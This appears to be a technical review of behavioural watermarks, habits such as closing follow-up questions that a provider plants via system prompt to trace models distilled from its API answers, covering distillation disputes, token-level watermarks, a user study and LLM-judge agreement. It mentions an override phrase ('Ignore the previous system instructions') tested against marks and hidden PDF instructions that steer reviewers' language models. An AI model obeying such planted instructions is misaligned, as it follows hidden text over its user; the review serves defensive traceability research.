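# Behavioural watermarks in model interactions: whether a teacher's conversational habits survive distillation and paraphrasing

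## Distillation through an API and the places a mark can be put

A behavioural watermark is a conversational habit that a provider deliberately gives its language model, such as ending each answer with a question about the user's situation, so that the provider can later recognise other models that learned from those answers. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) proposed the idea in *Asking Back* and tried it on 63 small models. It is part of a wider effort to make copying between language models, known as distillation, traceable.

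To distil a model is to train a second model, the student, to imitate the first, the teacher. A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Outsiders can usually reach a commercial model only through a paid API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text and receive text back, but this is enough for distillation. The distiller sends the teacher a list of prompts, such as coding problems and requests for advice, and stores the answers. The student is typically a smaller model that already has a general command of language. Training goes through the stored answers token by token, adjusting the student's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each token the teacher wrote a little more probable. After enough training,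 the student answers new prompts somewhat as the teacher would.

Distillation does not separate the content of the teacher's answers from their style. If the teacher ends its answers with a question, the student learns to predict that question's tokens along with the rest of the answer. A behavioural watermark relies on the student learning the teacher's habits in this way.

The provider sees the prompts, its own answers, the accounts, the payment details and the network addresses. It does not see whether a customer trains anything, how much of the training data came from its model, or what other data was used. It also does not see the student's weights unless the customer publishes them. Once a suspect model is on the market, the provider can often only send it prompts and read the answers, like any other user. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues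 (2024) considered both a provider that knows which of its answers a particular customer collected and one that does not. They judged the second case more realistic, because a distiller can avoid any identifiable account or hide behind other customers.

### The accusations of 2026

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling somebody else's model against the terms of service. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this to its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It put the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, over 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and over 13 million for MiniMax. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could reach.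 This helps explain why the company looked for coordination across accounts. According to Anthropic, resellers ran large networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once, and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic said that it had traced the campaigns "with high confidence" using matching network addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure, and reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors. In MiniMax's case, it also compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. None of this evidence came from testing the models that the three laboratories built. The three had not replied publicly when the trade site TechInformed reported the allegations.

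The dispute intensified in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported a reply from Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which Xia called a Guinness record. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers complained of a lack of evidence.

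In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They advised American companies to watch for anomalous accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful as training data. Altering the answers is meant to make the copied model worse, whereas a watermark leaves it usable but makes it recognisable as a copy.

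Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that China's foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations or smears", and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In KLKN-TV's later version of the story, the commerce ministry added that distillation "is a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures. The commerce ministry had already flatly denied in July that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

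An outsider has few ways to settle this. The accuser holds the account records, and a student that performs like its teacher may simply be a good model. A mark in the student's own answers would be a different sort of evidence, because a third party with access to the student could repeat the test.

### Four places for a mark

Yang and colleagues sort existing defences by where in the system the provider intervenes. Most of the research concerns the choice of words. The provider's software influences how each token is sampled, so that a long enough stretch of text carries a statistical pattern. A related method, antidistillation sampling, alters the same step to make the text less useful for training another model. A provider can also change the model's weights. In instructional fingerprinting, for example, the provider trains a signature into the model, so it must be able to retrain the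 teacher.

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the provider can rewrite or rearrange that too. The PART method reorders the intermediate conclusions, which preserves the information about the answer but disrupts the line of inference. This works only where customers receive the reasoning, and providers have begun to withhold it. Withholding it is a weak defence by itself. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) cites work that extracted hidden reasoning at scale, and other work that expanded short summaries into synthetic reasoning nearly as useful for training.

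Yang and colleagues propose putting the mark in the remaining place, the manner of conversation. The provider asks for a recognisable habit in the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. This requires neither retraining nor access to the token probabilities, so it could also be done by a company that builds its product on another firm's model and cannot change that model's word choice or weights.

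A habit that someone has planted differs from one that a model simply has. Yang and colleagues reserve "watermark" for a signal that the provider induces deliberately, and "fingerprint" for stylistic regularities that arise without intervention. Anthropic gives examples of fingerprints in its explanation of text watermarking, *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026): AI models are fond of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and overuse the word "quietly", and commercial detectors of AI text look for such tells. A fingerprint costs the provider nothing. But nobody chose how often it appears, and unrelated models may share it, so finding it in a suspect is weak evidence about where the suspect's training data came from. With a watermark the provider knows what it planted, when, and in roughly what share of the answers. (The literature is not consistent here. Instructional fingerprinting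 is deliberate, and would count as a watermark on this definition.)

### Marks in the choice of words

The standard example of a token-level watermark comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model writes each token, the software feeds the preceding token and a secret key into a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token. With δ = 2, the odds of any green token against any red one rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. Where several words would do, the text drifts towards green; where only one will do, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the bias changes almost nothing. To test a text, the holder of the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green each time, a text of T tokens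 by a writer who does not know the lists should contain about γT green tokens, and the test statistic is

z = (green tokens found − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In the paper's opening example, T is 36 and γ is a quarter, so we would expect 9 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The watermarked passage contains 28, more than seven standard deviations above the expected number. The probability of getting that many by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

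This test identifies text that the marked model wrote itself. Sander and colleagues showed that a student trained on such text also picks up a faint preference for green tokens, an effect they call radioactivity. Their teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, produced 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, once with a green-list watermark and once without. They then trained a Llama 1 student of the same size on mixtures in which the watermarked share ranged from 0 to 100%. The ordinary detector worked poorly on the student's text, because each green list depends on the tokens just before it and the student could have learned the preference only after combinations of tokens that it met in training. So they scored only tokens that followed combinations common in the teacher's marked text, and counted repeated cases only once.

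With these refinements, and without knowing which answers the student had seen, they reached p-values below 1 in 100,000 when 5% of the training data carried the watermark, provided they could run the student's weights. When they could only read the student's text, they needed about 10%. This text-only test used some 1.5 million tokens generated by the student, on the order of ten thousand queries, whereas about 100 tokens are enough to recognise the teacher's own writing. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many preceding tokens determine the watermark's lists. When all the training text carried the mark, the typical p-value was near 10⁻⁴⁴ for lists that depended on one preceding token, but about 0.04, which is very weak evidence, for lists that depended on four.

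Earlier experiments had supported the same conclusion. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes students that were deliberately trained to write watermarked text and learned to produce highly detectable watermarks. They lost this ability after further training on normal text, and they needed far more examples to learn watermarks that distort the text very little.

For a few years, radioactivity looked real but awkward to use through an API. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues at Meta introduced a method that works considerably better. They measure how the suspect's answers would shift the weights of a small, fixed third model, and compare this with the shifts from fresh teacher text written under the true key and under many decoy keys. If the suspect's text resembles the true key's text more than nearly all the decoys', they conclude that the suspect learned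 from the marked teacher. On 1,200 students distilled on mathematical reasoning, with the false-alarm rate held to one in a thousand, their method detected 79%, compared with 29% for the method of Sander and colleagues. For a watermark that depends on three tokens instead of one, the figures were 45% and 1.3%. Detection weakens if the distiller keeps training the student on clean data.

Token-level marks are also now in commercial use, though for another purpose. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. It said this was to comply with the EU AI Act and did not mention distillation. Its method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, replaces the random number that settles a choice between acceptable words with one derived from a key. Unlike the green lists described above, it does not push the model towards any set of words. Anthropic's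 help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now lists many earlier models, back to Claude Opus 3, and covers text that customers obtain through the API or cloud companies. The mark may be unreliable in six of the older models if customers change the settings for how randomly the model picks words, as API customers can.

Chang and colleagues designed their tests around low-distortion watermarks of this kind because deployed systems use them, and they cite Claude's. But their main experiments used a different scheme and a different teacher, so their detection rates do not directly apply to models distilled from Claude.

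### Why mark the conversation

A token-level pattern consists of particular words in a particular order, and a distiller can have another model reword the answers before training on them. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark. The distiller loses little by rewording, since a sound explanation or a correct solution remains so when reworded.

A conversational habit might survive paraphrasing along with the content. Suppose the teacher recommends a database and ends by asking how many users the reader expects. A faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word of that answer, but it will still end by asking about the number of users. This is the reason to put the mark in how the model interacts with its user rather than in its choice of words. Whether this works for paraphrased answers was still a conjecture when Yang and colleagues published the idea, because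 they paraphrased the questions sent to the teacher and left paraphrasing its answers to future work.

Another weakness of the habit is that, unlike a keyed pattern, it is in plain view. Someone who reads a few hundred answers that all end in a question may well notice, and can cut the last sentence from each. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to catch defensive countermeasures. A provider can make the habit less obvious by planting it in only a fifth of the answers, as Yang and colleagues did in two of their three designs, but the student then has fewer examples to learn it from.

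## How a system prompt creates the habit, and whether users mind it

A provider that wants a habit to appear in a fifth of its answers must decide what counts as the habit and which requests receive the instruction to show it. Yang and colleagues formalise these choices by defining a behavioural watermark as a triple (B, Π, ρ), where B is a marker function, Π is a trigger policy and ρ is a density.

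The marker function B takes a prompt and an answer and returns 1 if the answer shows the habit and 0 otherwise. It needs the prompt because a closing line that shows the habit in one exchange may be what the user requested in another. If someone asks for a riddle, for example, a question mark at the end of the answer is not evidence of the habit. In the experiments, another language model serves as B and judges each prompt and answer.

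The trigger policy Π picks a system prompt s for each incoming prompt p. The simplest policy uses one system prompt for everybody. A provider that wants the habit in only some answers can choose between an ordinary system prompt and one with instructions for the habit, either by following a fixed list or at random.

The density ρ is the share of the teacher's answers that show the habit under this policy:

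ρ = E[B(p, T_s(p))]

Here T_s(p) is the teacher's answer to prompt p under system prompt s, and E is an average over the prompts, the policy's choices and the randomness in the teacher's sampling. A provider can set the policy but not the density ρ directly, because ρ also depends on how well the teacher follows the instruction and on which prompts it receives. Distillers choose their own prompts, so a density measured on maths problems may not hold for a distiller who mostly requests essays.

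The definition doesn't limit how common the habit may be elsewhere. Using the word "the" would satisfy it, with a density close to 1, but would be worthless as evidence. A useful marker must have a density far above its baseline rate, which is how often a model shows the habit when nobody has induced it. Yang and colleagues measure the baseline separately.

### The three markers and their prompts

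The teacher in the main experiment was the 70-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3. The ordinary system prompt tells the model that it is a helpful assistant and should answer directly and completely. For the question markers, Yang and colleagues added an instruction to end each response with a follow-up question about the user's use case, technical environment or intended application, without shortening or postponing the main answer to make room for it. The full question marker (STRONG in the paper) uses this prompt for every request, while the 20% question marker (SOFT) uses it for only about a fifth of the training data.

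The 20% advisory marker (STYLE-CONTROL) uses a different prompt, which instructs the model to include a sentence of conditional advice somewhere in the answer. The prompt gives four patterns to follow, including "If you're aiming for…" and "In practice, this works best when…". The sentence must be a statement and fit naturally into the text, and questions are not allowed.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the markers with answers that students gave without a system prompt. When asked "what's 3 + 3?", a student built on Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and trained on the teacher's ordinary answers replied "6". Gemma students trained on marked answers also gave the correct sum, but each included something extra.

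| Marker in the training data | Share of rows with the marked prompt | What the Gemma student added |
|---|---|---|
| Full question marker | 100% | "What will you be using this calculation for in your project?" |
| 20% question marker | 19.34% | "What is the context in which you are calculating this sum?" |
| 20% advisory marker | 19.34% | "Worth noting: this approach is optimal for calculating sums", followed by a condition |

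The student's advice makes no sense, because it recommends the approach for cases where the number to be added is already known, on the grounds that this allows "straightforward multiplication". The judge still counted the marker as present, since it checks for a type of sentence regardless of quality. The questions are also out of place after such a simple sum. The instruction makes no exception for trivial requests, and the student did not learn to make one.

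Yang and colleagues' published figures for the advisory marker measure conditional advice, but they describe the marker inconsistently. They call it a "declarative restatement" in the abstract, specify in the introduction that it restates the user's request, and say in the results that it opens the response. The system prompt they print includes no instruction to do any of this. Under the judge's written rules, a sentence that only restates the request does not count, so a model that did what the abstract describes would score close to zero.

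The slip affects one of their predictions. They expect the advisory marker to be the hardest of the three to remove, because deleting a restatement would collapse the answer's framing. But most answers would lose very little if a sentence beginning "Worth noting" were deleted.

### How often the teacher complied

Yang and colleagues started with 4,500 prompts covering general instructions, mathematics, code and chat. They kept 3,009 and dropped the rest, mainly because those were too long for the paraphrasing software used in later tests. With the question prompt in front of every request, the teacher showed the marker in 90.93% of its answers. Some of the other answers may have been cut off before the closing question, since the teacher could write at most 1,024 tokens.

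The data for the two 20% markers was spliced together from marked and ordinary answers collected separately, rather than produced by switching system prompts during a live service. Marked answers were used for a fixed set of 582 prompts and ordinary answers for the other 2,427. Both markers use the same 582 prompts, so a difference between them cannot come from the choice of prompts. On those prompts, the teacher complied with the question prompt 91.45% of the time and with the advisory prompt 83.15% of the time. Of its ordinary answers, 0.20% contained a closing question of the right kind and 1.20% contained a sentence of conditional advice.

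The overall density of each data set is a weighted average of the marked and ordinary rows. As 582 of 3,009 rows is 19.34%, the sums are:

20% question marker: 0.1934 × 91.45% + 0.8066 × 0.20% = 17.69% + 0.16% = 17.85%

20% advisory marker: 0.1934 × 83.15% + 0.8066 × 1.20% = 16.08% + 0.97% = 17.05%

Both results match the published overall rates. The "20%" in the markers' names is therefore a target, and the teacher's actual rates were two or three points lower. To reach a true 20% at these compliance rates, a provider would have to attach the question prompt to about 21.7% of requests, or the advisory prompt to about 22.9%.

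The sums also estimate how many marked answers were accidental rather than planted. Roughly 5 of the 537 marked answers in the question data came from the ordinary prompt, compared with about 29 of 513, or nearly 6%, in the advisory data. Without being told to, models give conditional advice more often than they ask about the user's project, so the advisory marker is less distinctive from the start.

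These rates apply only if the customer does not object to the closing question. Anyone collecting answers could add "no follow-up questions" to each request. Yang and colleagues consider it plausible that this would remove the question, but they did not test it.

### Earlier watermarks made by prompting

Other researchers had already used prompts to mark text, usually to recognise the text itself and not a model trained on it. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models through Language Models*, used three models. The first writes a watermarking instruction to suit the user's prompt, and the second answers the prompt with that instruction in view. The third is a classifier trained to tell marked answers from unmarked ones. When GPT-4o wrote both the instructions and the answers, the classifier was right 95% of the time on a test set of 80 answers. With the smaller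 Mistral 7B and a data set of 20,000 answers, it was right 88.79% of the time.

Because the instruction changes with every prompt, nobody can state in advance what to look for. In the worked example, the user asks about genetic algorithms, and the instruction is to include the terms "selection", "mutation", "crossover" and "fitness function". The unmarked answer shown for comparison also contains all four. A classifier may still pick up another difference between the two answers, but it would be hard to explain to a court or a journalist what the mark was. A closing question is easier to explain because anyone can check for it.

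Dasgupta and colleagues also distilled their marking models into smaller ones. The classifier then separated marked from unmarked answers with 82 to 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That comes close to what Yang and colleagues wanted to know, but the smaller models had trained on pairs of marked and unmarked answers, and classifier accuracy does not measure how often a student shows a habit spontaneously.

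They also tried to switch the mark off with sentences such as "Ignore the previous system instructions", and detection stayed at 98% or higher. It is unclear how much this proves, because they describe adding the sentence to the user's prompt in one passage and to the finished answer in another, and adding it to the finished answer could not have suppressed the mark.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*, wrote fixed instructions instead and put them in the system prompt. They tried four:

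- insert an invisible character after every word
- favour words that begin with certain letters
- favour words from a supplied list
- make the first letters of successive sentences spell a secret string

Success depended heavily on the model. The researchers set their detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts. Under the instruction about first letters of words, it caught 0.6% of the answers from GPT-4o-mini and 99% of those from the more capable o3-mini. For the secret string, the figures were 3.6% and 100%, and for the word list, 32% and 93%. GPT-4o-mini had mostly failed to follow the harder instructions. Only the invisible character worked with both models, and paraphrasing can remove it.

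A later benchmark found that newer models do not all comply either. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same 500 questions under three kinds of instruction, again allowing 1% false alarms. When the models were told to make the first letters of their sentences spell out a given string, the mark was detected in over 98% of answers from seven of them, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When they were told to favour certain tokens from a list, the detection rate never exceeded 12%.

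Gemini 3 Pro reached 100% when instructed to favour certain initial letters, but it used them so heavily that the prose suffered. The text's perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for another language model to predict, rose from 4.33 to 67.61.

The models seem to follow an instruction better when it affects fewer parts of the answer. A preference for certain words affects almost every word choice, so the model has to keep favouring those words without damaging the meaning. A string of initials constrains only the start of each sentence. A closing question constrains only the last sentence, which is consistent with the 91% compliance that Yang and colleagues got from Llama 3.3.

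For a rough comparison with their result, a detector that flagged any answer closing with a question about the user's situation would catch about 91% of this teacher's marked answers and wrongly flag 0.2% of its ordinary ones. This is an easier task than hiding a pattern. The instructions about letters and word lists depend on a secret key, which lets the detector calculate how often a match would occur by chance. A closing question has no key, so its false-alarm rate depends on how often unrelated models ask such questions.

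Training can fix poor compliance. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 to follow their three kinds of instruction, which raised the average detection rate from 10% to 97%. But they had to change the model's weights, which a company building on somebody else's model often cannot do.

Prompted watermarks are already used in academic peer review. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, hid instructions in the PDF files of submitted papers, for example in text the same colour as the page. If a reviewer gives such a file to a language model, the resulting review contains a telltale mark, such as a particular phrase. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues, the machine learning conference ICML adopted a similar method in 2026 and identified 795 reviews as AI-generated, about 1% of the total.

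*SemTrace* (2026), the newest variant, uses the content of a response rather than its wording. The hidden instruction steers the model's choice between pairs of true facts from a document, and the detector checks which facts appear. Like a closing question, this choice should survive a faithful rewording.

### Whether users mind

A provider will not use a watermark that drives its customers away. The earlier studies mostly checked quality with automatic scores, whereas Yang and colleagues asked people. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, for instance, had a judge model rate o3-mini's answers, which scored 4.99 out of 5 without a watermark and between 4.28 and 4.81 with one.

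Of the 29 people who enrolled, 20 finished. Each held five ten-turn conversations with Llama 3.3 on topics they chose. One conversation used the ordinary system prompt throughout. In the other four, the software decided at random before each turn whether to use a marked prompt, with a probability of either 20% or 50%. The mark was either the closing question or the sentence of advice. Yang and colleagues ordered the conversations by a Latin square, which puts every condition in every position from first to last, so that tiredness or practice should not favour any of them. Neither the participants nor the experimenters were supposed to know which condition was running.

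After each conversation, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).

| Condition | Mean rating | Difference from ordinary prompt | Participants who rated it higher / lower / the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 3.55 | – | – |
| Question, 20% of turns | 3.45 | −0.10 | 5 / 7 / 8 |
| Question, 50% of turns | 3.55 | 0.00 | 5 / 7 / 8 |
| Advice, 20% of turns | 3.70 | +0.15 | 6 / 5 / 9 |
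| Advice, 50% of turns | 3.75 | +0.20 | 6 / 4 / 10 |

No mean is more than 0.20 from the baseline of 3.55. (Yang and colleagues write "within 0.22", but twenty whole-number ratings can only produce means in steps of 0.05.)

They had registered three statistical tests in advance. The Friedman test, which looks for any difference among the five conditions, found none (p = 0.72). Wilcoxon signed-rank tests compared each marked condition with the ordinary one. The lowest p-value was 0.41, far above the threshold of 0.0125 they had set to allow for four comparisons.

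Neither of these tests can show that users do not mind, because a small study will often miss a real difference. The remaining test, TOST (two one-sided tests), is designed to do that. It assumes that the true difference is at least as large as some margin, then checks whether the data contradict that assumption. The test rejected the assumption for all four marked conditions, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.0014.

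However, the margin was a full point on a five-point scale. That is the distance between "satisfied" and "neutral", and a company would be unlikely to accept such a drop in order to trace copies. If Yang and colleagues used the standard version of the test, a p-value of 0.0014 with a mean difference of zero implies a standard error of about 0.29 for the condition with questions on half the turns. The 90% confidence interval is then about −0.5 to +0.5. The study therefore rules out a large drop in satisfaction, but not a loss of nearly half a point. Yang and colleagues want a larger replication with a tighter margin.

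The sample also limits what we can conclude. The participants were lab members and people the researchers had invited, and some may have known what the lab was working on. The analysis leaves out nine people who dropped out, so if any of them left because the assistant annoyed them, the ratings don't reflect it.

Users can also be satisfied with a conversation and still notice the habit. Yang and colleagues list this study as evidence of stealth, and the form included an optional question about whether anything in the assistant's responses had seemed unusual, but they do not report the replies. Those replies would have been the most direct evidence on whether a distiller who reads the answers is likely to spot the habit. In the 20% conditions, the chance that all ten turns use the ordinary prompt is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so we would expect two of the 20 participants to have rated a "marked"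 conversation that had no marked prompt in it, and so no habit to notice.

Users are also likely to forgive a closing question in a chat about a topic they chose, where it can pass for politeness. But many API customers feed the answers straight into other software. A program that expects only a number or a block of code may fail when a question about the user's intended application follows it, and satisfaction ratings from chat users would not reveal this.

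For practical use, Yang and colleagues recommend the 20% question marker, possibly together with the advisory one. The ratings give some support to this recommendation but none to using the full question marker, since no participant rated a conversation in which every turn used the marked prompt. If the teacher complied as often in chat as it did on the training prompts, ten turns with the full marker would contain about nine closing questions, compared with about two at the 20% setting and four or five at 50%. Some users of commercial chatbots already complain about closing questions, and going from five to nine may turn a mild habit into a nuisance.

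## How an LLM judge counts the habit, and how far it can be trusted

An auditor who suspects that a model learned from the marked teacher sends the model prompts and counts the answers that show the habit. A few lines of code can check whether an answer ends in a question mark, and Yang and colleagues used such a check in a small preliminary experiment. But this check does not test what the question is about, and it cannot detect conditional advice. The main study produced 35,343 answers, so they had another language model read them.

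### From prompt to verdict

The answers came from 63 students built on three small pretrained models. Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 have about a billion parameters each, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has 0.8 billion. Yang and colleagues trained each model on seven versions of the teacher's data, three times per version with different random seeds. One version contained ordinary answers, and three contained the markers. The other three repeated the ordinary, full-question and 20%-question versions with reworded questions to the teacher.

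The audit used 1,000 new prompts from public collections of instructions, chat messages, mathematics problems and Python exercises. None matched a training prompt or shared its first 200 characters with one. The students answered without a system prompt, because an auditor cannot control how a suspect model is set up. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens.

The Qwen students often ran into this limit. Their base model tends to write out its reasoning before it answers, so on long mathematics and coding prompts they ran out of tokens mid-sentence, before any closing question could appear. Yang and colleagues therefore kept a prompt only if all 21 Qwen students ended their answers to it with a full stop, exclamation mark or question mark. They used the same selection for Gemma and OLMo so all students faced identical prompts. The filter removed 439 prompts, mostly mathematics and code, and left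 561.

The selection favours prompts with short answers. A student is less likely to run out of room before finishing a short answer, so the published rates are probably higher than they would have been on all 1,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that relative transfer (the student's rate divided by the teacher's) is unaffected to the extent that the selection raises both rates alike. However, they measured the teacher's rate on the 3,009 training prompts, not on these 561, so the selection could raise only the student's rate. They plan to measure the teacher on the 561 prompts as a check.

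Requiring a complete answer to end in punctuation is also a rough test, because it rejects finished answers that end in a line of code or a bare number. In the preliminary experiment, which had a 512-token limit, 525 of 1,000 ordinary answers failed the test, compared with 222 of the marked ones. Yang and colleagues think the ordinary answers overran the limit more often. Part of the gap may be because a student trained to end on a question mark nearly always passes.

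Small models also tend to end an answer by repeating a phrase until they reach the length limit. Before the judge is given an answer, a program trims any short pattern that repeats back to back at the end of the text. Every answer goes through this step, however the student was trained.

The judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, set to high reasoning effort. It sees the prompt, the cleaned answer and the marker's instruction, but not which model wrote the answer or what data that model trained on. It has to decide whether the answer follows the instruction, and it returns "yes", "no" or "abstain" with a quotation as evidence, a one-sentence reason and a confidence score. Yang and colleagues ignore the confidence scores, since language models are poor at estimating their own reliability. The judge is supposed to abstain only when an answer is too short, garbled or cut off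 to assess, and the calculation leaves these cases out:

transfer rate = yes / (yes + no)

Little depends on the abstentions. The published rates for individual students imply about three at most among each student's 561 answers.

The judge's instructions are to be conservative and to return "no" when uncertain. The first criterion in the advisory rubric is whether the model wrote the answer "with the intent to satisfy this instruction", but a later one also counts advice that arises naturally. A strict reader could therefore reject ordinary advice under the first criterion and accept it under the second.

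### Checking the judge against people

Three people who had not worked on the study marked 200 of the students' answers, 100 under each rubric. They used the same instructions as the judge, without worked examples or help from a language model. For each rubric, Yang and colleagues chose 50 answers that the judge had marked "yes" and 50 it had marked "no". They treated the raters' majority vote as the correct verdict.

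They report the agreement as Cohen's κ (kappa). Two raters who both say "no" most of the time will agree often even if they pay no attention, and κ allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes". The published percentages for the question rubric correspond to these counts:

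| | Raters: question present | Raters: question absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| Judge: no | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The judge and the raters agree on 92 of 100 answers. Chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.52 + 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.50, so κ = (0.92 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.84. On the advisory rubric they agree on 89 answers, and the same calculation gives κ = 0.78.

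| | Question rubric | Advisory rubric |
|---|---|---|
| κ, judge against majority of raters (95% interval) | 0.84 (0.72–0.94) | 0.78 (0.64–0.90) |
| Raters agreed with a "yes" (precision) | 94% | 86% |
| Raters agreed with a "no" | 90% | 92% |
| Agreement among the three raters (Fleiss' κ) | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The last row uses a version of κ for more than two raters. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more than the judge agreed with them, so the rubrics are reasonably clear. The results also compare well with those in other fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median raw agreement of 83% between LLM judges and experts across 13 studies.

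### The same judge at natural rates

These figures come from a sample in which the judge had said "yes" to half the answers. Across the whole study, it said "yes" to 22.3% of the answers it checked for questions and 3.7% of those it checked for advice. When Yang and colleagues reweighted the sample to match these rates, κ fell to 0.76 for questions and 0.40 for advice.

The reweighting also shows how many markers the judge missed, a figure the paper does not report. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge flags 37 as containing conditional advice, and the raters would confirm about 32 of those (86%). The raters would also find conditional advice in about 77 (8%) of the 963 answers the judge did not flag. The judge would therefore catch only 32 of the roughly 109 answers in which people would find conditional advice.

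| Per 1,000 student answers | Question rubric | Advisory rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judge yes, raters yes | 210 | 32 |
| Judge yes, raters no | 13 | 5 |
| Judge no, raters yes | 78 | 77 |
| Judge no, raters no | 699 | 886 |
| Share of markers the judge found | 73% | 29% |

Putting these counts into the formula for κ gives 0.76 and 0.40 again, so the table is consistent with the published results. By the raters' standard, about 29% of the answers checked for questions had the marker, compared with 22% by the judge's. For advice, the raters' figure is about 11%, three times the judge's.

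Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in κ for advice to the rarity of the marker and see no sign of unstable measurement. When one category dominates, κ can be low even if raters usually agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning, reports a κ of −0.11 for one set of ratings despite exact agreement of 78.6%. Chance agreement was so high that small fluctuations could push κ below zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ for this reason and reports raw agreement and two alternative measures designed for imbalanced data.

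κ is as low as 0.40 because the judge misses more than twice as many markers as it finds, not only because markers are rare. If it still flagged 3.7% of answers and was still right about 86% of them, but found 90% of the real markers, κ would be about 0.88.

PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa), one of those alternatives, would hide the problem. In a yes-or-no task, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one. At the natural rate, the judge and the raters agree on about 92% of the answers checked for advice, so PABAK is 0.84. But a judge that always answered "no" would agree with the raters 89% of the time and score 0.78 without finding a single marker. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its judge agreed with human labels 96% of the time, but a judge that called every citation real might have agreed as often. In a second sample with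 many more fabricated citations, the judge caught 78% of them.

The evenly split sample made the advisory judge look much better than it was. The judge found 43 of the 47 answers with real advice, or 91%, but that rate cannot hold in general. It also wrongly accepted 7 of the 53 answers without advice. At that error rate, it would have said "yes" to at least 13% of all answers, but it said "yes" to only 3.7%.

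Sampling answers by verdict is a sensible way to check a rare marker, as long as the analysis weights each answer properly. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for documented pregnancies in police crash reports, also sampled by the classifier's output. It found one missed case, which represented about five reports. The advisory rubric covered 27 students, or about 15,100 answers, and the judge marked about 14,600 of them "no". The sample includes only 50 of those, so each missed marker found in it represents about 290 answers.

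This makes the 29% very uncertain. Four wrong verdicts out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 19%. Over that range, the judge would find between 15% and 51% of the advisory markers. The same calculation for questions, with five misses out of 50, gives a range of 56% to 86%. So the judge probably misses at least half of what people would count as advice, but we can't conclude much more from this sample.

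### Errors that depend on the student

The calculation also assumes that the judge's "no" is equally likely to be wrong for every student, but the breakdown by training data suggests that the error rate differs between students.

For questions, the judge did worst on students trained on the full question marker. In a check of 16 of their answers, it labelled 8 "yes" and the raters labelled 11 "yes", so three of its eight "no" verdicts were wrong. κ for this group was 0.62. Yang and colleagues conclude that their transfer rates for the full marker are conservative, and the judge's missed cases support this. If three in eight "no" verdicts were wrong throughout the group, its average judged rate of about 65% would rise to 78%, though eight verdicts are far too few to establish the size of the correction.

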